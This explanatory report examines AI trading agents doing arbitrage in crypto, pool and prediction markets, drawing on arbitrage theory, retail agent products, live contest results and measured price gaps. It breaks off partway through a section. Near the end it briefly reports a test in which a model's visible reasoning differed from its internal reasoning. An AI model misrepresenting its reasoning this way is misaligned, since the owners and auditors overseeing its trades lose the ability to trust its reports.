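# What Autonomous AI Arbitrageurs Do to Fragmented and Weakly Regulated Markets

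## What is arbitrage, and what does an AI agent change?

Arbitrage is buying something where it is cheap and selling the same thing, or its exact equivalent, where it is expensive. Economists credit it with enforcing the law of one price, the principle that identical assets should cost the same everywhere, apart from trading costs. If a coin trades at 100 in one place and 101 in another, people who notice will buy in the first and sell in the second, and their orders push the two prices together. Banks and specialist trading firms once did this by hand. Computer programs now do most of it in the large markets, and since about 2024 AI trading agents have joined them. These agents are built on a language model or another learned model, and they choose and place trades themselves.

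Agents can look for price gaps around the clock and at low cost, including in markets that professional traders often ignored, such as smaller crypto exchanges, prediction markets (where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens), bookmakers, and other very small markets. In many of these, the same asset or bet trades in several places at once, under few rules. The effects of agents on price accuracy, on who loses money, and on the risk of crashes or collusion depend a good deal on which costs of arbitrage the agents lower.

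### Venues and their prices

A venue is any place where people can trade, such as an exchange, a blockchain pool, a bookmaker or a prediction market. Most exchanges run an order book, a list of waiting offers to buy and sell with their prices and sizes. A trader can add an offer and wait, or accept an existing one and trade at once. The spread is the difference between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. Exchanges charge a fee on each trade, quoted in basis points (hundredths of a percent). Large traders usually pay much lower fees than small ones, according to *A Truckload of Satoshis* (Nemmi, La Morgia and colleagues, 2026), a study of two crypto exchanges.

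An automated market maker (AMM) quotes a price by formula instead of using such a list. It is a pool of two assets on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. The best-known formula keeps the product of the two holdings constant. In a pool of 1,000 coins and 100,000 dollars, the price is 100 dollars per coin. A trader who takes out three coins must pay in about 300.90 dollars to keep the product constant, an average of 100.30 each, and the pool then quotes 100.60. Liquidity is how much one can trade quickly without moving the price much. In this pool, buying three coins moves the price by 0.6%.

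The formula doesn't account for prices elsewhere, so a pool's quote goes stale whenever news moves the outside price. In the model of *Optimal Trading Speed on Blockchain (2026)*, the gap between the two prices closes only when further news happens to remove it or an arbitrage trade brings the pool back to the outside price. The people who supplied the pool's assets bear the loss on that trade. They can avoid the loss by withdrawing their assets, but that doesn't close the gap.

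A market is fragmented when the same thing trades on several venues that no automatic link connects. Crypto is an extreme case, with hundreds of centralised exchanges as well as pools on many blockchains. Binance, the largest exchange, runs separate entities for different jurisdictions because the rules differ. A market is weakly regulated when it has few rules, or rules that nobody enforces, on manipulation, trading algorithms, halts and the identity of traders. Fragmented markets are often weakly regulated, but they don't have to be. For example, a country's licensed bookmakers can form a fragmented market that is closely supervised.

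### A gap of sixty cents

Suppose a coin costs $100.00 on exchange A and $100.60 on exchange B, and each exchange charges a 0.1% trading fee. An arbitrageur who buys a coin on A and sells it on B pays about $0.20 in trading fees and $0.15 to transfer the coin, keeping about $0.25 of the $0.60 price difference.

That margin leaves little room for delay. *When AI Agents Meet MEV* (Ye, Xu and Wu, 2026) estimates a daily volatility of 3.7% for ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, from prices between September 2025 and March 2026. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available from influencing the order of transactions on a blockchain.) If the price moves as a random walk, its volatility over ten minutes is roughly 0.3%. A trader whose coin spends ten minutes in transit would therefore lose money about one time in five, even though the gap was real at the start. Losses become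 more likely if other arbitrageurs are closing the same gap in the meantime.

*Building Trust Takes Time* (Hautsch, Scheuch and Voigt, 2018, revised 2020) estimates how large a price gap must be before a cautious trader acts on it, using minute-by-minute bitcoin order books from 16 exchanges between January 2018 and October 2019. The threshold rises with the trader's risk aversion, the volatility of the price on the selling exchange, and the length and unpredictability of the wait for coins to arrive. It averaged 121 basis points, or 1.21%, so the 60 basis points in the example would have fallen well short. About 84% of the observed price differences were within the threshold. Part of the wait arises because exchanges require several network confirmations before they credit an incoming coin, and each extra confirmation added about 7 basis points to the threshold. The estimate is closer to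 an upper limit than a typical figure because it assumes a trader who has no coins on the higher-priced exchange and cannot cheaply borrow any to sell.

The second trade can also fail. If B's price has dropped back to 100.00 when the coin arrives, the arbitrageur sells anyway and loses two fees and the cost of the transfer, 0.35 in all. A successful attempt earns 0.25, so seven attempts in twelve have to succeed to break even. Traders usually cannot tie the two orders together so that both happen or neither does. Nemmi and colleagues found this even within a single exchange, where arbitrageurs on Binance and Kraken have to place two separate orders with no guarantee that both will go through. The two sides differ more when one is a blockchain. *Second Thoughts (2026)* describes how the exchange trade goes through almost at once, while the blockchain trade has to wait for a place in the next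 block, which is not guaranteed.

Exchange A may also suspend withdrawals just after the purchase. The arbitrageur then owns a coin that is worth 100.00 on A but can't be sold on B, and carries both the coin's price risk and the risk that A never pays out. Other traders can anticipate this and will pay less for a coin on an exchange they distrust, so a visible price gap may reflect that distrust rather than a pricing error.

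Traders usually avoid the delay by keeping dollars on A and coins on B beforehand, trading on both at the same moment, and moving the coins later in bulk. *Cross-Chain Arbitrage (2025)* measured arbitrage between blockchains and found a median of 9 seconds between the two trades for people who worked this way, against 242 seconds for people who used a bridge, a service that moves assets from one blockchain to another. The faster method leaves money idle on both A and B, and a freeze on either one traps everything the trader holds there.

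### Why gaps survive

If arbitrage were free and instant, no price gap would last, and nobody would earn anything by looking for one. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) model this problem in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. Traders can learn part of an asset's return by paying a cost, and nobody can learn the rest. Traders who pay move the price when they act on what they learn, so those who did not pay can infer some of the information from the price for free. If the price revealed everything, nobody would have a reason to pay. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing, and someone could gain by paying again. The market can settle only between these extremes, at an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium" in which prices stay wrong by just enough to reward the people who correct them.

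Their worked case gives the size of the remaining error:

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

ρ² measures how closely the price tracks the information that traders can buy (1 is perfect), *c* is the cost of that information, *a* is traders' aversion to risk, and *n* is the quality of the information. If *a* and *n* are both 1, for example, the price misses about 22% of what traders could know at a cost of 0.1, and about 2% at a cost of 0.01. The amount of random, uninformed trading does not appear in the formula because more of it draws in more informed traders, until the price is as accurate as before.

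Grossman and Stiglitz were writing about what an asset is worth, which is more complicated than a price gap between two exchanges, but their logic still applies if *c* is the cost of finding and closing the gap. Software that lowers *c* should shrink gaps without eliminating them. Grossman and Stiglitz also conjectured that markets become thin when information gets very cheap, because traders who all know the same thing have less reason to trade with one another. So prices may become more accurate without the market becoming easier to trade in.

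The second classic explanation is that arbitrageurs can run out of money. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) uses a nearly ideal case to show that arbitrage needs capital and carries risk, contrary to the textbook claim. Suppose a futures contract on German government bonds sells for 240,000 marks in London and an identical contract sells for 245,000 in Frankfurt. The arbitrageur buys in London, sells in Frankfurt, and has to deposit a total of 6,500 marks with the two exchanges as security. If both prices move to 242,500, each exchange pays out 2,500. But if Frankfurt first rises to 250,000, the arbitrageur immediately owes the Frankfurt exchange 5,000 marks, even though the trade will make money in the end. Someone without the 5,000 has to close the position at a loss.

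Professional arbitrageurs mostly invest other people's money, which makes the problem worse. When a trade loses money, outside investors cannot easily tell whether the trade is good and the mispricing has widened, or the trader is bad. In an example from Shleifer and Vishny, an asset is worth 1 and pessimistic selling would push its price down to 0.70, but arbitrageurs spend all of the 0.20 they manage and hold it at 0.90. The pessimism then deepens. The arbitrageurs could have held the price at 0.80 if they still had 0.20, but they have lost money and their investors withdraw more on top of the loss. That leaves them with 0.164 and the price at about 0.76. They now hold less of the asset than they did at 0.90, so they have sold when buying would be most profitable.

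Brav, Heaton and Li (2010), in *The limits of the limits of arbitrage*, tested this argument by comparing shares whose returns swing a lot for company-specific reasons, which makes them riskier to bet on, with steadier shares. They found that limits to arbitrage explained well why overpriced shares stay overpriced, but not why underpriced shares stay underpriced. A plausible reason is that correcting an overpriced asset means selling something the arbitrageur may not own, which is harder than buying. An arbitrageur has the same problem when a coin is expensive on exchange B and they have none there to sell.

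### Which costs the software lowers

The cost of an arbitrage comes from finding the gap, checking that the two things really are the same, executing both trades, tying up capital, and bearing the risk that something goes wrong in between. Rule-based bots and AI trading agents affect these costs differently. A rule-based bot follows instructions that somebody wrote in advance, while an AI trading agent forms its own view of what to do next. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes the agent as a loop that takes in market information, draws on a memory of earlier decisions, reasons about what to do, places the order, and feeds the result back in. According to *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026), early trading algorithms automated a rule, machine-learning models automated a prediction, and agents automate the whole chain from information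 to action.

Not all learned traders contain a language model. The European Central Bank (ECB) separates language models from reinforcement learning systems, which arrive at a strategy by repeated trial and error. Both count as AI trading agents here, but the table concerns the language-model kind because its ability to read and write sets it apart.

| Cost | Rule-based bot | Language-model agent |
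|---|---|---|
| Finding the gap | Large cut wherever prices arrive in a standard format | Further cut in small markets that nobody had connected |
| Checking sameness | None; a person does it beforehand | Large cut, with errors |
| Executing | Large cut, down to milliseconds | Little directly; it can write the bot |
| Tying up capital | Little | None |
| Bearing risk | Less time between the two trades | None, plus some new ways to be wrong |

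Binance shows how far plain bots had already pushed the first and third rows. Nemmi and colleagues searched 36.5 billion trades made there from 2017 to 2023 for cases where someone converted one coin into another through a third because it was cheaper than converting directly. They found 402 million likely cases. Total profit was 31.2 million dollars, or about eight cents per case, which is too little to be worth trading by hand. The two trades came to follow each other within 10 milliseconds.

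Every such bot, however, needs a programmer to connect it to a venue and tell it what to compare. This fixed cost is a good part of why professionals stayed out of markets where the whole year's profit might be a few hundred dollars. An agent that can write its own connecting code for thousands of small markets reduces that cost. Some of the systems in the survey by Xia and colleagues already revise their own strategy code between decisions.

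Earlier trading bots did not check whether two assets were really the same. One bitcoin is much like another, but two event contracts (which pay a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens) can look identical and differ in a sub-clause about deadlines or sources. A trader who misses the difference holds two separate bets instead of a hedge. Language models can read the clause. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration? (2026)* gave five leading models 259 contracts from the prediction market Polymarket whose outcomes users had disputed, asked each model about each contract three times, and compared its majority answer with the official ruling. The models roughly reproduced the rulings, but they differed clearly in how often they agreed with them and how often they changed their answers between runs. Models should do better on ordinary contracts, since disputed ones are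 the hard cases. But an arbitrageur needs many small gains to cover one large loss, so the error rate still matters more than the average gain.

A language model helps least with execution. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production (2026)* reports a large live trial in which 3,505 agents called their model 7.5 million times in 21 days, or about once per agent every fourteen minutes. Competing bots respond in milliseconds. Some of the agents' slow pace was surely a design choice, but it makes sense for the agent to find the opportunity and write the code, and for an ordinary bot to trade. Ye and colleagues warn that an agent following nearly fixed rules leaves a pattern that others can learn. A transfer across a bridge is also visible to everyone before it arrives, so a rival can use the whole delay to trade ahead of it.

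Neither kind of software does much to reduce the need for capital. According to Ye and colleagues, the price gap, as a share of the price, has to exceed the trade's fixed cost divided by its size. They measured average gaps of 0.044% between Ethereum and Arbitrum, a cheaper blockchain that runs on top of it, and 0.013% between Arbitrum and a similar blockchain called Base. On a 10,000-dollar trade, those gaps are worth 4.40 and 1.30 dollars before fees. The researchers estimate that trades of that size are profitable in 63% of the time windows between Arbitrum and Base, while routes from Ethereum need trades of 50,000 dollars or more to do comparably well. The software does little to reduce risk either. In the researchers' model, the best trade size halves when the variance of the price doubles, and the developer sets the agent's tolerance for risk. A higher tolerance exposes the owner to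 more of the risk without reducing it.

Shleifer and Vishny considered a market with a vast number of tiny arbitrageurs, each risking so little that capital never runs short. They dismissed this possibility because millions of small traders do not have the knowledge to do arbitrage. An AI agent could supply that knowledge. It could also trade its owner's own money, so there would be no outside investors to withdraw funds after losses. Robinhood (2026), the American retail broker, already lets customers connect an outside agent to a separate account that holds only what they deposit in it. But fixed costs weigh most on small trades, and an owner who sees the balance fall can switch the agent off, which has much the same effect as an investor withdrawing. Small agents may well find and check more arbitrage opportunities than Shleifer and Vishny thought possible, but provide rather little capital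 that stays invested through losses.

### What "autonomous", "cheap" and "persistent" mean

People use the word "autonomous" loosely. In this report it means that no person approves each trade, though a person has set the goal, the budget and the limits. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) surveyed more than 1,900 crypto projects carrying an AI label and concluded that many had launched before any solid standard for autonomy existed. It treats autonomous execution as a matter of degree, as does Gong, who defines the depth of autonomy as how far a system can act without human approval. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* describes agentic AI as systems that take autonomous action towards specified goals by using tools and learning from feedback.

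"Cheap" refers to the cost of watching one more market. Fees, transfers and capital cost an agent as much as they cost anyone else. "Persistent" means that the program keeps looking day and night without a break. It does not mean that the program can hold a losing position until the gap closes, which takes capital.

### Three kinds of evidence

Evidence about arbitrage software comes from market data, simulations and live deployments, and people often use a finding from one to support a claim about another.

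Market data record real trades with real money, but rule-based bots make most of them. Trading firms so far use autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research, according to *Agents of change*, a speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability (Breeden, 2026). Public trade data from crypto exchanges also carry no trader identifiers, so Nemmi and colleagues had to infer which trades belonged together from matching amounts and timing. They tuned the method towards pairs that made a profit, so failed attempts drop out and arbitrage looks safer than it is.

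*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market and found that the price stayed closer to fair value as language-model agents made up more of the market, for all three model families tested. The setting contributed to this result, because a formula moved the price in response to net orders and the agents shared accurate information, which real arbitrageurs cannot count on. Simulated markets can also produce good prices without clever traders. In a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder, described in Aldridge's *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), simulated traders who bid at random and were barred only from making losing trades came close to the efficiency of human traders. Of the 80 studies in the survey by Xia and colleagues that tested a complete trading system, only 47 reported explicit trading costs. Omitting those costs from the two-exchange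 example more than doubles the gain, from 0.25 to 0.60.

Some studies combine real market data with simulated trading. Ye and colleagues took their price gaps from 23,000 real trades but simulated the agents exploiting those gaps, so their results show what an agent could have earned if its orders had gone through as modelled.

Live deployments are the newest and scarcest kind of evidence. The 3,505 agents in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* traded real ether in a market of 12 joke cryptocurrencies in February and March 2026. A second group, from June, used mostly pretend money at live prices. Neither group showed any skill at predicting price direction. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital (2026)*, which also covers agents with real user funds, treats its live results on profit and herding as observational because users chose their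 own settings instead of being randomly assigned them. Both trials mainly tested agents that bet on which way a price would go. Arbitrage doesn't require that prediction, so these results are little help in judging whether an agent that does well at arbitrage would make money.

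## Who runs AI trading agents, and do they make money?

Most publicly visible AI trading agents belong to retail customers of brokers and crypto platforms. Large financial firms use language models widely but keep people in charge of trades. Public evidence on profits therefore comes mainly from retail products and contests. Start-ups run many of these contests to promote their other products.

### Agents inside brokerage apps

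Robinhood opened its platform to outside agents on 27 May 2026. A customer connects an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that gives AI models access to outside data and services. The agent can read the customer's holdings across Robinhood but can trade only with money in a separate account. The customer gets a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap. According to the small print, the customer bears all losses, and Robinhood does not supervise or audit the agents. The agents could trade only shares at launch. Options soon followed, and in July Robinhood said crypto would come soon, according to The Information.

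Customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July and more than 150,000 by late September, equal to about half a percent of Robinhood's 29 million customers. Many were experimenting. A Robinhood vice president told The Information that some customers used the accounts mainly for research, and others set agents against each other or against their own trading. Roberts (2026) wrote in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. The company's own figure counts uses of its tools, including requests for data, and works out to about 200 uses per account per day, most of which could be price checks.

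In September Robinhood (2026) announced agents built into its app, so customers no longer need to link one themselves. The customer picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and gives it instructions in plain English. By default the customer must approve each trade, and an agent is autonomous only after the customer turns that setting off. Robinhood also sells data feeds for the agents, mostly at 5 to 10 dollars a month. A single 10-dollar feed costs 12% of a 1,000-dollar account each year. Robinhood earns most of its revenue from customers' trading, so it benefits when agents trade more, whether or not the customers profit.

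Public, a smaller American broker, instead uses the language model to turn a customer's stated strategy into fixed rules, which the customer approves before they run as ordinary code (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). The resulting bot can trade event contracts on Kalshi, a large American prediction market, or use Kalshi's prices as a signal for other investments.

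Coinbase, the American crypto exchange, and the broker eToro let customers connect their own agents through MCP, much as Robinhood did in May. Binance, OKX and Bybit have added agent features too, according to *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026). The head of Coinbase's institutional business told Ang that algorithmic traders had used machine learning for years and that agents were "the next step". Some crypto projects build the agent themselves. Polystrat, from the Olas project and its developer Valory, trades on Polymarket around the clock for its owner.

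These account numbers don't show whether the customers make money. In July, The Information wrote that it was probably too early for even the firms involved to judge.

### From market data to a filled order

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each of six language models 10,000 dollars to trade on Kalshi, and later ran the same models with real money on Polymarket. Every 15 to 45 minutes, separate software sent each model the current prices, each contract's settlement rules, the account's cash and open positions, and a summary of recent wins and losses.

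The model could then search the web and consult its own notes. Its instructions were to estimate the probability of the event, check which side of the contract would win under each outcome, work out the expected profit after fees, and choose a size. The software checked that the account had enough money and that no more than 15% of the account went into one market, then sent the order.

Orders often failed at this point because nobody was offering contracts at the price the model had set. Prices could also have moved since the cycle began. When an order went through, the software valued the new position at the highest bid, so a contract bought at 50 cents with a best bid of 48 showed an immediate loss of 2 cents. Gaps of 2 to 5 cents between bid and offer were common. To close the position on Kalshi, the agent had to buy the opposite side, here at 52 cents, and the exchange then paid $1 for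 a pair that had cost $1.02.

Owners' instructions also matter a good deal. In the 21-day trial with real ether in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, owners who wrote concrete, numerical instructions made a profit 4.2 times as often as the typical owner. In the later trial, the risk tolerance setting largely determined how much the agents borrowed, and they borrowed just as much in the most volatile markets as in the calmest.

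### The live contests

The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by Nof1, a start-up whose main business is a system for building trading agents. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the design of the first season, in which six models each received 10,000 dollars to trade on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange, using only numerical data and without human intervention. The season ended on 3 November 2025. Nof1 later ran four more contests in which eight models traded American technology shares, and a Bloomberg article that ThinkAdvisor (2026) reprinted gives the results.

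ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* and Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* agree on the first season's two winners, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max with a final balance of about $12,230 and DeepSeek with $10,489, but give different losses for the other four models. By either set of figures, the six models together lost 28% to 30%.

| Test | Length | Traders | Result | Source |
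|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first season | Just over two weeks | 6 models | 2 in profit | ForkLog, Benzinga |
| Alpha Arena, technology shares | Two weeks | 8 models in 4 contests | 6 of 32 results in profit; about a third of the money lost | ThinkAdvisor |
| Prediction Arena, Kalshi | 57 days | 6 models | All lost, by 16.0% to 30.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Prediction Arena, Polymarket | Four weeks | The same 6 models | 5 lost and 1 never traded; average loss 1.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
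| Joke cryptocurrencies, real ether | 21 days | 3,505 agents on one model | 16.2% in profit; typical account lost about half | *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* |

Fees account for part of the losses. Nof1 found that trading costs dominated the early results of Alpha Arena because the models traded too often for small gains. Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* reports that Qwen3 Max, which still won, had paid 1,565 dollars in fees by 31 October, or 16% of its starting money. The agents trading joke cryptocurrencies paid 2.3% on every trade, so a coin had to rise about 4.8% for them to break even.

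Fees don't explain all the losses, though. The second group in the same study, which traded mostly pretend money at live prices, lost $217,000 in seven weeks and would have lost $148,000 even without fees. The simulation also understated the losses because it filled orders of any size at the market price. Over four days in August, these agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a matched sample of retail traders on the same exchange.

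The contrast between Kalshi and Polymarket is harder to interpret. On Kalshi the models chose from a fixed list of markets, and 71% to 97% of the positions they held to the end, depending on the model, were bets on the weather. On Polymarket they could search the whole exchange and generally traded less. They may have chosen better there or simply had less money at risk.

### Skill and luck

On 31 October 2025, DeepSeek was leading Alpha Arena with $14,764. Three days later it finished second with $10,489, a loss of 29%. Datawallet lists its leverage (the size of its bets relative to its own money) at 12.9. If that applied to the whole account, a price move of a little over 2% against it would have caused the loss. An early version of xAI's Grok 4.20 had a similar run in Prediction Arena. It was up 15.5% after 17 days of correct predictions, lost 9% in a single session when several related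 bets settled against it, and ended the test on Kalshi down 20%.

When results are this unstable, some model will nearly always make money. According to ThinkAdvisor, the blogger Jim Moran tracked 11 market contests and found at least one profitable model in each, but the median model made money in only two. Zhang and colleagues report no significance tests.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured how much luck affects returns by testing six models in 91 runs on replays of three periods in the American stock market (a rally, a slow fall and a crash). When only the random seed changed, two runs of the same model differed in final return by 5.2 percentage points on average. The best and worst models in the 2026 period were 8.7 points apart. A live contest gives each model only one run, so its results are weak evidence of which model is better.

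Wang also split each return into what the agent would have earned by holding the market and a few common styles of share, and the remainder, called alpha, which would reflect skill at picking shares. No run had a statistically significant alpha. The typical buy or sell ranked at the 54th percentile when compared with the same decision made on random shares from the same sector, where 50 means no skill. These were small and mid-sized models, so the result may not hold for the strongest ones.

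Tests on past data can overstate profits. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share after good company news and sells it short after bad news. The rule appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when each headline was treated as available from the start of its calendar day, which let evening news affect a trade made that afternoon. When headlines became available only at the minute of publication, the rule lost 0.067% per trade. Models may also have memorized the test period. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was asked how shares had moved during 2022, without being given any data, its ranking of the moves had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual ranking. The correlation fell to 0.25 for months after its training data ended.

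*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of 18 trading studies, proposes asking three questions about a reported profit: what the agent could have known when it decided, why the researchers selected this strategy over the others they tried, and how the agent's decisions became portfolio returns. Live contests provide a good answer to the first question, because agents trade before the outcomes are known, but usually a worse answer to the second.

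The losses are somewhat better evidence than the wins because they recur across markets and organisers. But the models in a contest often make similar bets, so six losing accounts amount to fewer than six independent results. More importantly for arbitrage, none of these contests gave the models the task of closing price gaps.

### Bots on Polymarket's leaderboard

Some traders on prediction markets clearly make money, and many of them appear to be programs. *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* (Chepkova, 2026) reported that 14 of the 20 most profitable wallets on Polymarket's public leaderboard are bots. People often cite this figure as evidence that AI has taken over prediction markets.

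Chepkova attributes it to "a simple review" and gives no criteria for classifying a wallet as a bot. A public blockchain shows when a wallet traded, how much and at what price, but not what software it ran. A reviewer can infer automation from trades at every hour of the day or reactions within a second, but a fixed rule and a language model would both produce those patterns.

The strategies that Chepkova describes seem to follow fixed rules. One wallet reportedly turned about 300 dollars into more than 400,000 within a month by trading contracts on where crypto prices would be in 15 minutes. It bought whenever the odds on Polymarket lagged behind prices on Binance and Coinbase. Other wallets bought both sides of a contract when the two together cost less than a dollar. These trades depend on speed, which is what a language model helps with least.

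The leaderboard also lists only winners, so it cannot show how likely a new bot is to succeed. Bots hold fourteen of the top twenty places, or 70%, but they would hold about that share with no advantage if they did 70% of the serious trading on Polymarket.

### Forecasting is a different skill from arbitrage

AI systems have become very good forecasters. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before, according to the news agency AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). On a separate set of questions from May to August, the ten best bots statistically tied with ten professional forecasters, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The professionals had been far ahead in spring 2025.

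Forecasting contests reward accuracy, so a forecaster who copied the market's odds on every question could score well. Trading on those odds would earn nothing, because a trader profits only by estimating the odds better than the market does. Prediction Arena tested models from late 2025, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Current models might well do better, so the losses in that test are weak evidence of what agents can do at the end of 2026.

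An arbitrageur can make money without a forecast more accurate than the market price. Suppose "yes" costs 46 cents on one prediction market and "no" on the same event costs 50 cents on another. Buying both costs 96 cents and pays one dollar whatever happens, for a gain of 4 cents before fees. A forecaster who puts the chance of "yes" at 55% would buy only the "yes" contract. If that estimate is right, the trade gains 9 cents on average but loses 46 cents nearly half the time.

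Forecasting skill can help an arbitrageur estimate how likely two similarly worded contracts are to settle differently. Beyond that, the Metaculus result gives little reason to expect agents to be good at arbitrage.

### What nobody has recorded

Whether AI agents make markets more accurate or more fragile depends on what happens when many of them trade in the same place. Contests mostly follow each agent separately, with stakes too small to move prices. Few of the studies of language-model traders surveyed in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observe agents trading together in a live market, and none records coordination across firms in one. Most of the evidence on such questions comes from simulations. The closest example is the 3,505 agents that traded joke cryptocurrencies, but they all ran on one company's platform and used the same model, so they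 can't show how agents from rival firms would behave towards each other.

Records of individual decisions are also incomplete. Ren and colleagues argue that to reconstruct a trade, an auditor needs the information the agent had and when it arrived, the agent's reasoning, its exact model version, the link between its intention and the order, and any human intervention. None of the studies they reviewed records all five. Rerunning the agent is not a reliable substitute, because in one study they describe, leading models given identical inputs repeated their decisions between 50% and 96% of the time. The agent's explanation may not help much either, since in one Alpha Arena test a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning.

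Professional traders remain cautious about AI agents. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts*, reported in late November that traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. According to ThinkAdvisor, JPMorgan and the hedge fund Balyasny use AI for nearly everything except trading decisions. The trading firm Optiver gave language models the exam its interns take, and reported in *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)* that the latest ones could price simple scenarios and outline basic strategies. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said that handing a model money and letting it run was "not a thing yet", though he sells the software he thinks such a model needs.

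Public contests may understate what agents could do inside a large firm. Moran expects the same agents to do better at a good hedge fund, which has its own research and better execution. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that none of the AI bots he tracks has shown a lasting edge. He expects that when such strategies start to work, the people running them will keep quiet for some time. If so, the public record will overrepresent agents that lose money and may be slow to show when agents start to make money.

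## Do arbitrage bots close price gaps in crypto?

Bots have closed most price gaps between exchanges where money and coins move freely. In 2017 and 2018, bitcoin's price could differ between exchanges for days. Recent gaps for the largest coins are mostly a few hundredths of a percent. Larger gaps remain where an arbitrageur needs something software can't supply, such as permission to move money out of a country.

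### How large the gaps were and are

Makarov and Schoar, in *Trading and Arbitrage in Cryptocurrency Markets* (2020), studied bitcoin trades on 34 exchanges in 19 countries. Prices on different exchanges repeatedly drifted apart and stayed apart for hours, and sometimes for days or weeks. According to their slides, arbitrageurs could have made well over a billion dollars in total between December 2017 and February 2018. In a 2019 summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they point out that crypto, unlike regulated share trading, has no rule that investors must get the best available price, so only arbitrageurs keep prices in line across exchanges.

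The gaps were much larger between countries than within them, and smaller when people traded one cryptocurrency for another. Slow software would have left gaps everywhere, so this pattern points to capital controls, which are legal limits on moving money across borders. Suppose a coin costs $100 in New York and the equivalent of $105 in a country with such limits. An arbitrageur can buy the coin in New York and sell it abroad for local currency. To repeat the trade, they have to convert that currency to dollars and send the money home, which the limits prevent. The premium can then last as long as local demand stays strong. Makarov and Schoar found that gaps between countries opened up when bitcoin was rising, and widened most where the premium was already high.

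The review *Cryptocurrency as an Investable Asset Class* (2025) gives much the same reasons for price differences: capital controls, withdrawal limits, trading costs and slow settlement. Most recent measurements come from blockchains, where trades are public, so the size of today's country premiums is less clear.

Ye and colleagues compared the prices traders paid for ether within the same ten seconds in pools on Ethereum and Arbitrum. The median gap was 0.031%, and one gap in ten was above 0.086%. The sample covers only 28 minutes of one day in March 2026. Prices in two Ethereum pools with different fees differed by 0.049% on average, slightly more than the average gap of 0.044% between the two blockchains. Most of the measured gap therefore probably comes from trades happening at slightly different moments rather than from the separation of the two blockchains.

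*Quantifying Observable High-Frequency Swapping on Arbitrum* (2026) compares the prices that frequent traders got in Arbitrum's pools over a full year with centralised exchange prices in the same second. Most got prices up to 0.1% better in the pools, and a small group got prices more than 0.2% better. The traders' exchange accounts are private, so nobody can confirm that they were closing gaps.

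Gaps can be larger in tightly regulated markets if closing them takes a lot of capital. *Implied ETF Carry Rates and the Limits of Arbitrage in Segmented Bitcoin Markets* (2026) compared two American ways of betting on bitcoin's future price: futures on the Chicago exchange CME, and options on funds that hold bitcoin. The financing cost built into the price was on average 2.58 percentage points higher for the futures, though it was sometimes lower. A trader can buy the cheaper exposure and sell the more expensive one, but probably has to post collateral for both positions as if they were unrelated. Shleifer and Vishny described the same problem in their example of German bond futures.

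Fear that an exchange will fail also keeps gaps open, and the direction of the gap depends on what customers can still withdraw. Coins that customers can't withdraw trade at a discount, as in the first section's example. If the exchange blocks dollar withdrawals but still releases coins, the coins trade at a premium because customers buy them to get their money out. An arbitrageur who trades against either gap takes on the risk that other customers are trying to escape.

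### Between two centralised exchanges

Holding dollars on the cheaper exchange and coins on the more expensive one removes the wait, but an order may still be only partly filled. In the sixty-cent example from the first section, suppose the arbitrageur buys ten coins on A at 100.00, but buyers on B want only six at 100.60 and will pay 100.15 for the other four. After trading fees of 0.20 per coin, the six earn 2.40 in total and the four lose 0.20, so the profit is 2.20 instead of 4.00.

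Successful trades also use up the stock. After enough of them, all the coins are on A and all the dollars are on B. The trader then has to send both back. The coins take minutes, but the dollars may take days because they go through banks. If B is in a country with capital controls, the dollars may not come back at all.

Little profit is left in the busiest markets. Nemmi and colleagues studied arbitrage within single exchanges and found that profits per trade fell on Binance as the bots got faster. On Kraken, a smaller exchange, they found almost 2 million likely arbitrage trades up to May 2023, worth about 50 cents each, compared with eight cents on Binance. Less competition on Kraken may explain the difference, although the two exchanges also charge different fees.

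### Between a centralised exchange and a pool

The pool described earlier holds 1,000 coins and 100,000 dollars, so its price is 100 dollars per coin. If news lifts the price on a centralised exchange to 105 dollars, the arbitrageur buys coins from the pool and sells them on the exchange until the pool's price also reaches 105.

Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, so everyone who saw the news competes to be first in the next block. The operator of a randomly chosen computer on the network has the right to add that block and usually sells it to a specialist called a block builder. Arbitrageurs pay builders for good positions, and builders use that money to outbid one another for the right to add the block.

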